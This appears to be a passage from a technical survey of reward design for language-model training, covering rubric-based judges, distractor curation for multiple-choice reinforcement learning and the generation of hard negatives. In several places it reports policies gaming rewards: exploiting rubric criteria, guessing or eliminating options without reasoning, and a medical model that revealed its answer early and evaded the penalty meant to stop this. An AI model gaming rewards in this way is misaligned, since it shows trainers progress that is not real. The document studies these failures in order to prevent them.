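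Using more pairs helps filter out criteria that separate a single pair only by chance. *SibylSense* (2026) includes a baseline prompt that shows several pairs and asks for criteria that separate most or all of the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Support Vector Rubrics learns its weights from nearly 35,000 pairs, so a criterion that worked on one pair by chance should get little weight. Neither approach removes a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as a general preference for longer responses.

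Shen, Qiu and colleagues discard criteria that favour the responses of a small Llama model over those of GPT-4o. This removes criteria that reward worse answers, but it keeps criteria that reward any stylistic habit more common in the stronger model.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests a criterion by editing responses to violate or meet it. In its example, the prompt asks which of four numbers is prime, and the proposed criterion requires two separate reasoning steps. Editing a good response to violate the criterion removed its whole justification, so a judge preferred the original and the criterion looked valid. But a second response already justified the answer in one step, and splitting that step in two didn't improve it, so the method rejected the criterion. Of these replies, this one addresses the objection most directly, because it checks whether meeting the criterion improves a different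 response.

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a judge that picks the right response bases its choice on the right difference. Their judge lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Factual errors and missed requirements are material, while length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt specifies them. The judge then turns the material differences into a rubric and applies it to choose a response. To produce training examples, a teacher model writes the rubric from the list of differences without seeing the responses or the known preference, so it can't easily invent criteria to defend a verdict.

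Reinforcement learning then trains the judge with

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × share of the reference differences that the judge found

If the reference evidence has four points and the judge finds three, the judge earns 0.75 for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. Each of the judge's claims can match only one point, and claims beyond the number of reference points don't count. Without that limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

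| Training of the 8B judge | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Right verdict without matching evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Plus a reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Plus the full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge more accurate on RewardBench but nearly doubled the share of right verdicts that lacked matching evidence. That result matters for anyone who trains a judge on preference labels. The full reward's reduction of that share to 5.1% is less informative, because the full reward directly trains the judge to match the reference evidence, which another model wrote. The gain on RM-Bench is more independent support for the full reward. Even so, a judge can list the right difference without having relied on it. A better test would be to edit that difference out of the response and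 see whether the verdict changes.

Chen and colleagues also say their judge outperforms all open-source reward models, but *CDRRM* reports higher scores for a judge of the same size, 92.0% on RewardBench and 85.8% on RM-Bench.

### Which judges trained a policy

Preference accuracy shows how well a judge ranks responses that already exist. Some of these studies also trained a policy on the verdicts.

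| Method | What the rubric writer or selector sees when a new prompt arrives | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | The prompt | DPO |
| CDRRM | The prompt and both responses | None |
| QUBRIC | The prompt, a teacher's response and the policy's response | GRPO |
| Support Vector Rubrics | The prompt | None |
| RightDiff | The prompt and both responses | DPO |
| Shen, Qiu and colleagues | The prompt and eight sample responses | Dr. GRPO |

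In the DPO experiments, the judge only labels pairs of finished responses. On ArenaHard, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 51.3 to 52.9 with OpenRubrics and to 56.4 with RightDiff. It reached 55.1 with Skywork, an ordinary reward model that uses no rubric, so the benefit of a rubric at this stage is small or uncertain.

Online training is a harder test because the policy can learn to exploit the criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues report that their reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10 to 20% for other rubrics. Each run measured its reward with its own rubrics, so these percentages don't show which policy improved more. Scores on separate benchmarks are better evidence, and the policies trained with their method also scored higher there than those trained with other rubrics.

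A contrastive rubric can miss faults that become more common during training, as QUBRIC's shopping assistant shows. When it was trained with only the prompt-specific criteria, its average helpfulness rose from 54.8 to 69.7, but duplicate recommendations increased from 2.8% to 13.2% and invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. The criteria came from differences between the teacher's and the policy's responses before training, so they were unlikely to cover faults that the policy developed later. Adding five general criteria aimed at these faults reduced duplicates to 1.6% and invented identifiers to 7.7%, and helpfulness fell by less than a point.

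## Multiple-choice training, where the model sees the distractors

In the designs so far, the policy writes its completion without seeing the distractor. In multiple-choice training, it sees all the distractors, and the usual right-or-wrong reward has no margin term. The distractors still matter because they determine which mistakes lose the policy its reward.

### Reward for flawed reasoning

Guo and colleagues, who described the guessing and elimination shortcuts, call a reward spurious when the policy picks the right option after flawed reasoning. They write its probability as

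p(spurious reward) = p(flawed reasoning) × p(right option | flawed reasoning)

p(right option | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the chance that the policy prefers the right option for some other reason, such as ruling out the others.

Suppose half of the completions to the beriberi question contain flawed reasoning, and λ is 0.2. If the options besides thiamine are granite, basalt and quartz, s might be 0.9. The policy picks thiamine after flawed reasoning with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.05, or 0.77, so 38.5% of all completions earn a spurious reward. If the alternatives are riboflavin, niacin and vitamin C, s might be 0.2, and the share drops to 10.5%. Adding six more minerals to the granite, basalt and quartz would only lower the share to 37%, because extra options make a random guess less likely to succeed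 without making thiamine harder to find by elimination.

Models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options. GPT-5 picked the right one 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Some of the written reasoning eliminated options that were false in themselves, such as one in which spiders eat grass. In other cases the model guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. Balepur and colleagues therefore don't treat all of this success as a flaw. It is still a problem for training, since the policy gets the same reward whether or not it used the question.

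*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that could see the options while reasoning tended to score well above what they scored with free-text answers. When models had to finish reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options. Replacing an option with "No other option is correct" reduced the advantage of reasoning with the options in view, but making the options harder did not reliably reduce it.

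Both studies tested models that had already been trained. *Med-RLVR* (2025) trained a small model by rewarding correct answers to medical multiple-choice questions. The model learned to open its reasoning with a statement such as "The correct answer is C" and explain afterwards. A penalty for this didn't work because the model revealed the answer early in other ways.

The form of the options can also reveal the answer. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which trains a model on questions about video, asks its question writer to keep all four options within 10 to 15% of the same length and never to make the right one the longest or shortest. A second model then tries each question without the video, and the method discards any question that this model can answer with high confidence.

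### The weakest, a random and the strongest distractor

To test distractor quality, Guo and colleagues started with ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and kept the right answer and one distractor. They chose that distractor by its strength:

strength = times the model chose this distractor / times it chose any wrong option

The counts come from eight sampled attempts at the ten-option question. If a model answers thiamine three times, riboflavin four times and niacin once, riboflavin has a strength of 0.8, niacin 0.2 and the other seven distractors 0.

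They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on the resulting two-option questions and tested them on 1,413 questions with all ten options.

| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model in training | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Strongest for the model in training | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| Strongest for the other small model | 52.25 | 46.94 |
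| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model | 51.13 | 46.41 |

Compared with choosing a distractor at random, choosing the weakest one lowered the score by 3.1 points on Llama and 6.8 on Qwen2. Choosing the strongest raised it by only 0.8 points on Llama and 0.3 on Qwen2, or about eleven and five test questions. The standard error of a single score here is about 1.3 points, so these gains may well be noise. The loss on Qwen2 is far too large to be noise. The loss on Llama is less certain on its own, but it is in the same direction.

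The gap between weak and random distractors is surprising because a random distractor is often weak too. The weakest distractor is always one the model never chose, since eight attempts can cover at most eight of the nine distractors. But if the model's wrong answers fall on only three distractors, a random draw will also pick one it never chose two-thirds of the time. A minority of questions with a tempting alternative may therefore be enough to keep training useful. When designing a dataset, it matters more to avoid filling it with absurd alternatives than to find the best distractor for every question.

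Distractors that DeepSeek-V3.1 mistakenly picked as answers did slightly worse than random ones, by 1.3 points on Llama and 0.25 on Qwen2. Guo and colleagues conclude that distractors work best when they match the errors of the model in training. The direction of the results supports this, but most differences are too small to settle it. A stronger model also answers many questions correctly in all eight attempts, so every distractor for those questions has a strength of zero and the choice among them is arbitrary.

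With weak distractors, the share of questions that the policy answered correctly in every sampled attempt rose quickly during training, and its completions became shorter. Questions it always answers correctly provide no training signal, much as an easy negative provides little once it saturates a log-sigmoid reward. With strong distractors or all ten options, fewer questions were answered correctly in every attempt, and completions stayed longer. A designer can track both measures without extra work, though shorter completions could also mean that the questions need less reasoning.

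### How many options

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of options from two to ten, drawing the distractors at random. The table shows accuracy on the two-option and ten-option tests, and average accuracy across tests with two, four, six, eight and ten options.

| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test (%) | Llama, 10-option test (%) | Llama, average (%) | Qwen2, 2-option test (%) | Qwen2, 10-option test (%) | Qwen2, average (%) |
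|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 63.06 | 77.61 | 46.66 | 58.86 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 65.46 | 72.15 | 48.57 | 59.20 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 66.06 | 71.17 | 49.68 | 59.08 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 65.89 | 67.68 | 48.37 | 57.22 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 65.78 | 68.68 | 50.07 | 58.75 |

The policy usually does best when its training questions have as many options as the test questions, so adding options does not steadily improve it. The best training count matched the test count on all five tests for Llama and on three of five for Qwen2. Scores for neighbouring training counts often differ by less than a point, so the main finding is that large mismatches hurt performance. Guo and colleagues add that training on too few options generally does more damage than training on too many, but they base this on scores rescaled by the spread within each test. In plain percentage points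 it holds for Llama, but Qwen2 loses 8.9 points when trained on ten options and tested on two, and only 3.4 when trained on two and tested on ten.

Part of the mismatch comes from a bias toward certain letters, which is unrelated to reasoning. After training on two options, both models favoured the letters A and B on ten-option questions, even though the right answers were spread evenly from A to J. Training on ten options made the choice of letters nearly uniform. The problem also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on ten options was 62.6% before training, 62.9% after training on two options and 67.9% after training on ten.

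One remedy is to write extra distractors. Expanding two-option questions to ten with distractors the model wrote itself raised Llama's score from 52.44% to 56.12% and Qwen2's from 46.66% to 50.71%. Distractors written by larger models gave almost the same results, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that matching the test format matters more than the writing model's knowledge. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because adding options also makes it more likely that one of them is tempting. When the test format is unknown, they suggest training on a mix of option counts, which scored within half a point of the best single count on both models.

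### Iterative Distractor Curation

Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC) rewrites the distractors before training and leaves the question and the right answer alone. Guo and colleagues applied it to about 10,000 four-option questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in these steps:

- Measure: the model that will later be trained answers the question several times. Distractors that it chose at least once stay.
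- Fill: if fewer than three distractors remain, a generator, by default Qwen2.5-32B, writes the missing ones. The model tries the question again, and the new distractors that it chooses at least once stay.
- Replace: once three distractors are in place, the generator writes a rival to the weakest. The rival takes its place if it has the higher strength.
- Select: after seven rounds, the method picks the version with the most effective distractors and, among equals, the one that the model answered correctly least often. Original distractors fill any places still empty.

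A separate check rejects new distractors that mean the same as the right answer. The procedure takes about an hour and a half on eight H200 processors, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. It is this fast partly because the model answers with only a letter, and no written reasoning, when the method measures a distractor's strength. The method therefore finds distractors that mislead the model when it answers quickly, and some may mislead it less once it reasons during training.

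Strength is also an imperfect measure for the replacement step, because it is a distractor's share of the wrong answers, regardless of how many there were. If the model errs only once in eight attempts, the distractor it chose has a strength of 1. If it chooses two distractors four times each, both have a strength of 0.5, although they are much more effective. The final selection partly corrects this by preferring versions that the model answers correctly less often. The paper's worked example doesn't help readers judge the improvement, because it prints the same three distractors before and after curation.

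The table compares IDC with training on the original questions and with three ways of converting them to short-answer form. The scores are averages over five medical tests.

| Training | Qwen2-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original questions | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 |
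| Questions rewritten by a model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| IDC | 42.62 | 51.90 |

Guo and colleagues report gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points over the untrained models. Ordinary training on the original questions accounts for part of these gains, and better distractors add 1.73 points on Qwen2 and 2.45 on Llama. IDC's lead over the best conversion is also 1.73 points on Qwen2, but only 0.99 on Llama.

Even with repeated runs, the smaller gains are less secure than they appear. Guo and colleagues trained with three random seeds and found that IDC averaged 42.55% on one model and 51.83% on the other, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points on each. The row for training on the original questions gives 39.33% and 48.59%. Those figures match the main results for the untrained models, not for the models trained on the original questions, so the row is probably mislabelled. If so, the repeated runs show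 that IDC's scores are stable but don't repeat the comparison with ordinary training.

The choice of generator made little difference. Across five generators, including the model in training, IDC averaged between 41.5 and 42.6% on Qwen2 and between 51.9 and 52.5% on Llama, always higher than with the original questions. Using the other small model to measure distractor strength lowered Qwen2's average by 0.7 points and raised Llama's by 0.2. So the full method doesn't clearly benefit from tailoring distractors to the model in training, though using one model for everything is convenient.

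### Auditing the rewards

Guo and colleagues also checked whether better distractors reduce spurious rewards. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the answer and the reasoning in sampled completions, and people verified its judgments. On 200 pairs of responses to MedQA questions, the share with a right answer but flawed reasoning fell from 0.260 to 0.110 with IDC. On 400 pairs from MMLU-Pro, it fell from 0.241 with two options to 0.095 with ten.

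These are shares of all responses, but the share of rewards that are spurious matters more for training. Harder options also lower the number of right answers. If accuracy fell from 65% to 50%, for example, the spurious share of rewards would fall from 40% to 22%, which is a substantial improvement but a smaller one than the drop from 0.260 to 0.110 suggests.

Going from two options to ten cut the spurious rate to about two fifths of its original level. If flawed reasoning had stayed equally common and always ended in a random guess, the rate would have fallen to one fifth, so the policies were probably also ruling options out. Cleaner rewards did not always produce a better policy. Ten-option training raised Llama's average over the five test formats by 2.7 points compared with two-option training, but left Qwen2's average almost unchanged.

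IDC needs the check for equivalent answers because a synonym of the right answer is the most tempting distractor. In 35,000 rounds on 5,000 questions, the check caught 652 candidates that meant the same as the answer. These came from 222 questions (4.44%), or about three per affected question. In one case, the pair was "Vitamin B1" and "Thiamine". If that candidate had passed, a policy that reasoned correctly would have had to choose between two right options, and would have lost its reward whenever it picked the one not marked correct.

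The check's instructions call two answers equivalent only if their meanings are completely identical, so a distractor with a different meaning that is also correct would pass. The 4.44% therefore measures how often the check found a problem, and the number of faulty distractors that remained is unknown.

### Removing the options instead

Several developers avoid these problems by not training on multiple-choice questions. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Moonshot, excludes them from reinforcement learning, along with true-or-false and proof questions. It also drops any remaining question that a model can guess within eight attempts without reasoning, which would probably remove the beriberi question in any format. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), from ByteDance, converts multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions. *FEVO* (2025) does something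 similar in finance and uses the options to build several new questions from one. For example, a question about beriberi with riboflavin among its options could yield another about what a lack of riboflavin causes.

In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model once on a mixture of multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and once on the same mixture with the answer options removed. Removing the options raised the average over seven benchmarks from 55.66% to 56.87%. Akter and colleagues suggest that this was because the model could no longer earn rewards by guessing. But the gain was larger in mathematics (2.3 points) than on general questions (0.8 points), although the mathematics data was open-ended in both runs. One of the two mathematics tests also has only 40 problems, so a few changed answers could explain much of the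 difference.

Some multiple-choice questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options, so Akter and colleagues discard them when converting questions to free-answer form. Free answers also bring back the problem of matching different wordings, which a language model can help with. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to compare free answers to mathematics problems with the reference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the ground truth, its results scored 0.97, while multiple-choice results scored 0.26.

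Guo and colleagues object that conversion throws away distractors that experts designed to expose particular misconceptions. Their results support keeping the distractors, but the tests favour policies trained on multiple choice. Four of the five medical tests are multiple-choice, so a policy trained on converted questions is tested in a different format. The fifth, PubMedQA, has yes, no or maybe answers, though Guo and colleagues count it as a short-answer test. On PubMedQA, IDC beat all three conversions with Qwen2 and lost to all three with Llama.

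Training that improves a model's multiple-choice scores may not improve its answers when no options are given. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same questions in four formats and fine-tuned GLM4, a 9-billion-parameter model, on them. Training only on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2%, but open-ended accuracy stayed at 26.6% and fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.6%. With the same number of training examples, putting 30% of the questions into all four formats raised open-ended accuracy to about 30.7%. This was supervised training on worked answers, and reinforcement learning might transfer better. Training one policy with IDC and another on converted questions, then grading both on free answers, would settle the matter.

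Open-ended tasks can also be converted to multiple choice. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) takes tasks that have no checkable answer and has the policy choose between candidate responses in random order. This makes the reward easy to verify, but the policy practises judging responses instead of writing them.

A designer could also hide the options from the model and use the expert-written distractors only for scoring, as in a likelihood margin. Guo and colleagues did not include this in their comparison.

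### Larger models and other subjects

The experiments with IDC used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the generator, IDC beat training on the original medical questions by 0.8 to 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, by 0.6 to 1.7 points on Qwen2-7B, and by 2.4 to 3.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Much stronger policies may benefit less, because the method relies on their mistakes. If a policy nearly always answers correctly, almost every distractor has a strength of zero, and the few candidates it does choose are more likely to be correct answers. Frontier models are far more capable than any model tested here, so the method might need much harder questions to help them.

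Medicine also suits the method unusually well, because it has many diseases, drugs and vitamins that are easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues tried only one other subject, law, where IDC raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.3% to 71.1% over three runs. The test set had only about a hundred questions, so this gain is roughly three questions. Mathematics would be a harder case, because a policy can often substitute each option into the equation, which rules out plausible distractors as quickly as absurd ones.

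## Producing distractors and checking that they are wrong

Few tasks come with expert-written wrong options, so a designer who wants to hide the distractor from the policy usually has to produce one. The distractor has to be wrong, but a vague or mistaken completion has to match it about as well as it matches the reference. These requirements conflict because the alternatives that match best are often correct.

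| Source | Example when the reference is thiamine | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to another question | "The left ventricle" | Free, and almost never correct | Too easy |
| Small edit of the reference | "Vitamin B2" in place of "vitamin B1" | Cheap, and changes one fact | Traces of the edit |
| The policy's own error | "Riboflavin", if the policy sometimes gives it | Already tempts the policy | The checker may have rejected a right answer |
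| A model trained to write errors | A fluent argument that polished rice lacks riboflavin | The supply doesn't run out | Costly, and has a style of its own |

### Unrelated answers and near misses

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared the first kind of distractor with closer ones. They trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights, on the same Mistral-7B model. One learned to produce right answers to the school science questions in ARC, and the other learned to produce wrong ones. Their method, Likra, scores a candidate answer by

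score = log p(answer | question, right-answer model) − log p(answer | question, wrong-answer model)

Unlike a margin, which compares two answers under one model, Likra compares the same answer under two models. The wrong answers affect this comparison only because the second model is trained on them.

Fine-tuning on the right answers to 6,615 questions raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.3%, while Likra reached 81.2%. Much of Likra's gain came early, when going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Replacing the right-answer model with the untrained model gave a similar learning curve.

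For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the wrong answer could be "salt water" (another option for the same question), "reduce the energy requirements" (a wrong answer to a different ARC question) or "is playing the piano" (from an unrelated test). Even the unrelated answers brought Likra to 70%, above ordinary fine-tuning, but near misses like "salt water" worked best.

Hamdan and Yuret find it surprising that unrelated text is useful. A likely reason it helps is that a model trained on answers unrelated to the question learns to ignore the question, so the likelihood it assigns to an answer mostly reflects how common the wording is. Subtracting that likelihood keeps common phrases from scoring well just because they are common. A model trained on near misses can also learn which wrong answers are plausible.

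On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a description continues, Likra scored 96.3%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. That gain is harder to interpret because people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the wrong-answer model may have learned partly to recognise machine-written text. Hamdan and Yuret tested only multiple choice and did not use the score to train a policy.

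Unrelated distractors did worse when a reward model had to learn from them directly. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to score an image's own caption above a wrong one. When the wrong captions came from other images, the reward model ranked 99% of its training pairs correctly but did worse than the untrained model on a preference benchmark. According to their analysis, this is because with unrelated wrong captions, the best possible reward measures whether caption and image share a topic, which doesn't help choose between two captions that are both on topic.

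### Small edits and the policy's own errors

Li and colleagues instead used edits that change one fact, such as turning "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence". A program made 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. With equal numbers of pairs, the linear layer scored 3 to 4 points higher on the benchmark when trained on the edits than when trained on a curated preference dataset. This advantage may be specific to frozen models, since the score from the curated pairs rose by 11 points when all the weights were trained.

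A longer reference contains more details that an editor could change. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026), a paper on document retrieval, has a model list what a passage must contain to answer the query, then break exactly one requirement. For a passage on the cause of beriberi, the editor could replace thiamine with riboflavin, shift the passage to how the body uses thiamine, or change a condition such as the diet or the period. The list also records which requirement each distractor breaks, so a reviewer knows what to check.

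*RePair* (2026) edits in the opposite direction, from wrong to right. It collects apparently wrong results that a retrieval system scores highly, discards any that are actually valid alternatives, and makes the smallest edit that corrects each of the rest. The original is used as the hard negative and the edited version as the positive.

An advantage of using real mistakes as distractors is that the policy is known to make them. Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice results somewhat favour such distractors, and Lee and colleagues sampled theirs from the model itself where they could. Li and colleagues tested the idea by retraining their reward model on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own right and wrong outputs, labelled by automatic checks. When they used this reward model to pick the best of 16 captions, the share mentioning an object missing from the image was 5.1 percentage points lower than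 among the policy's default captions. Reward models trained on edits gave no such improvement.

The retrained model scored 61.5% on a preference benchmark, against 66.9% for the same-sized model trained on edits, which is a reason not to choose distractors by benchmark accuracy. The same check was used to label the captions and measure the improvement, so the result applies only to missing objects, not to accuracy in general. The benefit for policy training is also unproven. One round of DPO on verified pairs lowered the policy's rate of invented objects from 44.6% to 41.4%, but random pairs lowered it to 41.2%.

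Edits that imitate the policy's errors may not fully substitute for real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used artificial multiplication errors that covered nearly all of the model's natural mistakes, but training on them did not teach models to correct themselves. Self-correction is a different skill from scoring an answer, so this is only weak evidence about distractors.

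### A generator with a reversed reward

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model specifically to write convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The procedure has three steps:

- Train a reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, so that it gives sound-looking work a high score.
- Train a generator with GRPO to reach wrong answers through reasoning that the reward model and a judge both rate highly.
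- Pair the generator's wrong solutions with right solutions from the model that is to be improved, and train that model with DPO.

The generator's reward is

- 1 + a × reward model's score + b × judge's score, if the format is valid and the answer is wrong
- b × judge's score, if the format is valid and the answer is right
- −1, if the format is invalid

Here a and b are weights. The format rule closes an easy exploit, because a solution with no readable answer also counts as wrong.

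The table compares the resulting distractors with ordinary ones (wrong solutions found by sampling) and with those from a generator trained on a judge's ratings. Every model had already been through reinforcement learning. The averages over seven benchmarks are recalculated from the individual scores because the paper divides the sum of seven scores by eight.

| Distractors used in DPO | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
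|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Sampled wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Generator trained on a judge's ratings | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Generator with the reversed reward | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

DPO with negatives from the reversed-reward generator scored 0.9 to 5.0 points higher than DPO with ordinary negatives, but only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than no DPO. The abstract reports an average gain of 2.03% over the models trained with reinforcement learning, which is more than these scores support, whether the figure is in percentage points or relative.

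The comparison with ordinary negatives also depends heavily on GPQA, a four-option science test. After training on sampled wrong solutions, the 3B model and Llama both scored exactly 21.21% on it, which is below the 25% expected from guessing and may reflect a formatting failure. Without GPQA, Llama scored 28.5% when trained on sampled solutions and 27.8% when trained on the generator's. The results show that ordinary negatives can do harm after reinforcement learning, but they are weak evidence that a special generator is worth the extra work.

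Di and colleagues also report that their reward model scores the generator's errors almost as highly as correct solutions. The generator was trained to get high scores from that same reward model, so this doesn't show that a policy would be likely to make those errors.

When an ablation removed the requirement that the generator's solutions be wrong, DPO on those solutions lowered the original 7B model's mathematics average from 33.3% to 27.0%. With the full reward, DPO raised it to 34.5%. The drop probably occurred because DPO was making correct solutions less likely. This could happen with any source of distractors, and checking each generated answer against the reference before using it would take very little work.

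### A later step as the distractor

A distractor can also be true but out of place. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, built such distractors for a model that grades steps in mathematical solutions. Given the first part of a solution, their method, PRISM, treats the correct next step as the positive and a later step from the same solution as the negative. This expanded about 26,000 human-labelled pairs to about 220,000 without new labelling.

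These negatives are hard because the later step concerns the same problem, comes from the same author and may contain no error. The grader can't reject it for its topic, style or arithmetic, and has to check whether it follows from the preceding steps. Agrawal and colleagues thought that steps from other problems would be too easy to reject, that artificial edits would be too likely to leave detectable traces, and that model-written errors would need too much filtering.

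But a later step can also be a valid next step. For example, after a solution reaches (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, its author might write "one of the factors must be zero" and then "so x = 2 or x = 3". A more concise solver would write the roots immediately, and PRISM would label that step wrong. The same happens when a solution computes two independent quantities, since either could come first. The reward therefore favours one author's pace and order.

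| Training | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Right steps rejected (%) | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| 12,000 pairs without later steps, compared | 60.6 | 7.2 | 67.3 |
| 132,000 pairs with later steps, each step scored alone | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| 132,000 pairs with later steps, compared | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

PRISM accepts far fewer wrong steps but rejects three times as many right ones. Mislabelled negatives could explain some of that increase, but a stricter grader would also reject more right steps. Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs in which the starting model already prefers the later step, which probably removes some valid steps and some of the most instructive wrong ones. On ProcessBench, the combined score barely changed on two of the datasets and fell by 1.9 points on olympiad problems.

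They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on each grader's scores. Accuracy was higher with PRISM than with the starting grader on school arithmetic (42.5% versus 31.2%) and MATH-500 (15.8% versus 14.2%), but slightly lower on two harder tests. The table doesn't include the untrained policy, so it isn't clear how much either grader helped.

### Three sources in one benchmark

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges of AI agents with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. The judge has to pick the better trajectory in each pair. About 70% of the trajectories are natural runs by several models, 8% contain rule-based changes, and 22% contain minimal edits.

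A rule might drop the user's budget limit or make the agent repeat a failed call unchanged. To make a minimal edit, a model adds one fault to the agent's visible text in a high-scoring trajectory, leaving the recorded tool calls and results alone. The procedure discards an edit if it changes the user's request, accidentally contradicts the tool results, or makes the trajectory recognisable by its length or format.

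A panel of judges, separate from the models that wrote the trajectories, scores each trajectory, and another judge then confirms the preference within each pair. Two people also compared the trajectories in 291 pairs, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task.

The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%, where guessing gives 50%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model averaged 69.2%. GPT-5 scored highest on refusing unsafe requests, at 84.8%, but only 45.8% on the hardest planning tasks. Newer judges may do better. Qwen-Plus also wrote some of the trajectories, which might have helped it. Wang and colleagues break the results down by task and length but not by source, so we can't tell whether edited errors were easier to spot than natural ones.

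Judges' scores on Plan-RewardBench gave some indication of how useful they were in practice. When judges picked the best of four attempts by a tool-using agent, Qwen-Plus raised the agent's score on a separate benchmark from 48.7% to 55.1%, while a judge near chance on Plan-RewardBench raised it only to 49.4%.

### When the distractor is correct

Suppose a careless procedure chooses "vitamin B1" as the distractor for "thiamine". The table shows illustrative probabilities for four completions and compares the resulting margins with those obtained when "riboflavin" is the distractor.

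| Completion | "Thiamine" | "Vitamin B1" | "Riboflavin" | Margin against riboflavin | Margin against vitamin B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains polished rice | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 3.87 | 0.04 |
| Same, and asks for the chemical name | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4.50 | 3.11 |
| Same, and asks for the letter and number | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.13 |
| Vague, and asks for the chemical name | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 3.00 |

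The plain explanation is correct and specific, but its margin against vitamin B1 is almost zero because it supports both names equally. The vague completion scores 3.00 because it contains a phrase that separates the two synonyms. In a GRPO group of these four, the mislabelled distractor gives the plain explanation an advantage of −0.44 and the vague completion +0.91. With riboflavin as the distractor, their advantages would be +0.70 and −1.51.

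Adding good distractors reduces the error if the reward averages the margins, but helps much less with InfoNCE. With riboflavin as the only distractor, the reference has a 98% chance of being the right pick given the plain explanation, but adding vitamin B1 as a second distractor lowers this to 51%.

Searching for hard distractors makes such errors more likely. Zhang and colleagues point out that as a retrieval system improves, more of its highest-scoring "wrong" passages are correct ones that nobody has labelled. *ARHN* (2026) reports that these errors create conflicting gradients in training, which push the system away from relevant content. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, reports that reducing them raised one system's score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 81.9 to 84.1.

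### Traces of the edit

A distractor can be wrong and still teach a reward model the wrong lesson. Li and colleagues show that a reward model trained to separate positives from negatives tends towards

reward = log( how common the text is among positives / how common it is among negatives ) + constant

up to a scale factor. Anything that is more common on one side therefore affects the reward. Suppose 60% of the machine-written distractors begin with "Notably" and only 15% of the references do. On this feature alone, a completion that begins with "Notably" loses log 4, or about 1.4, whether it is right or wrong. A policy could recover that reward by changing its first word.

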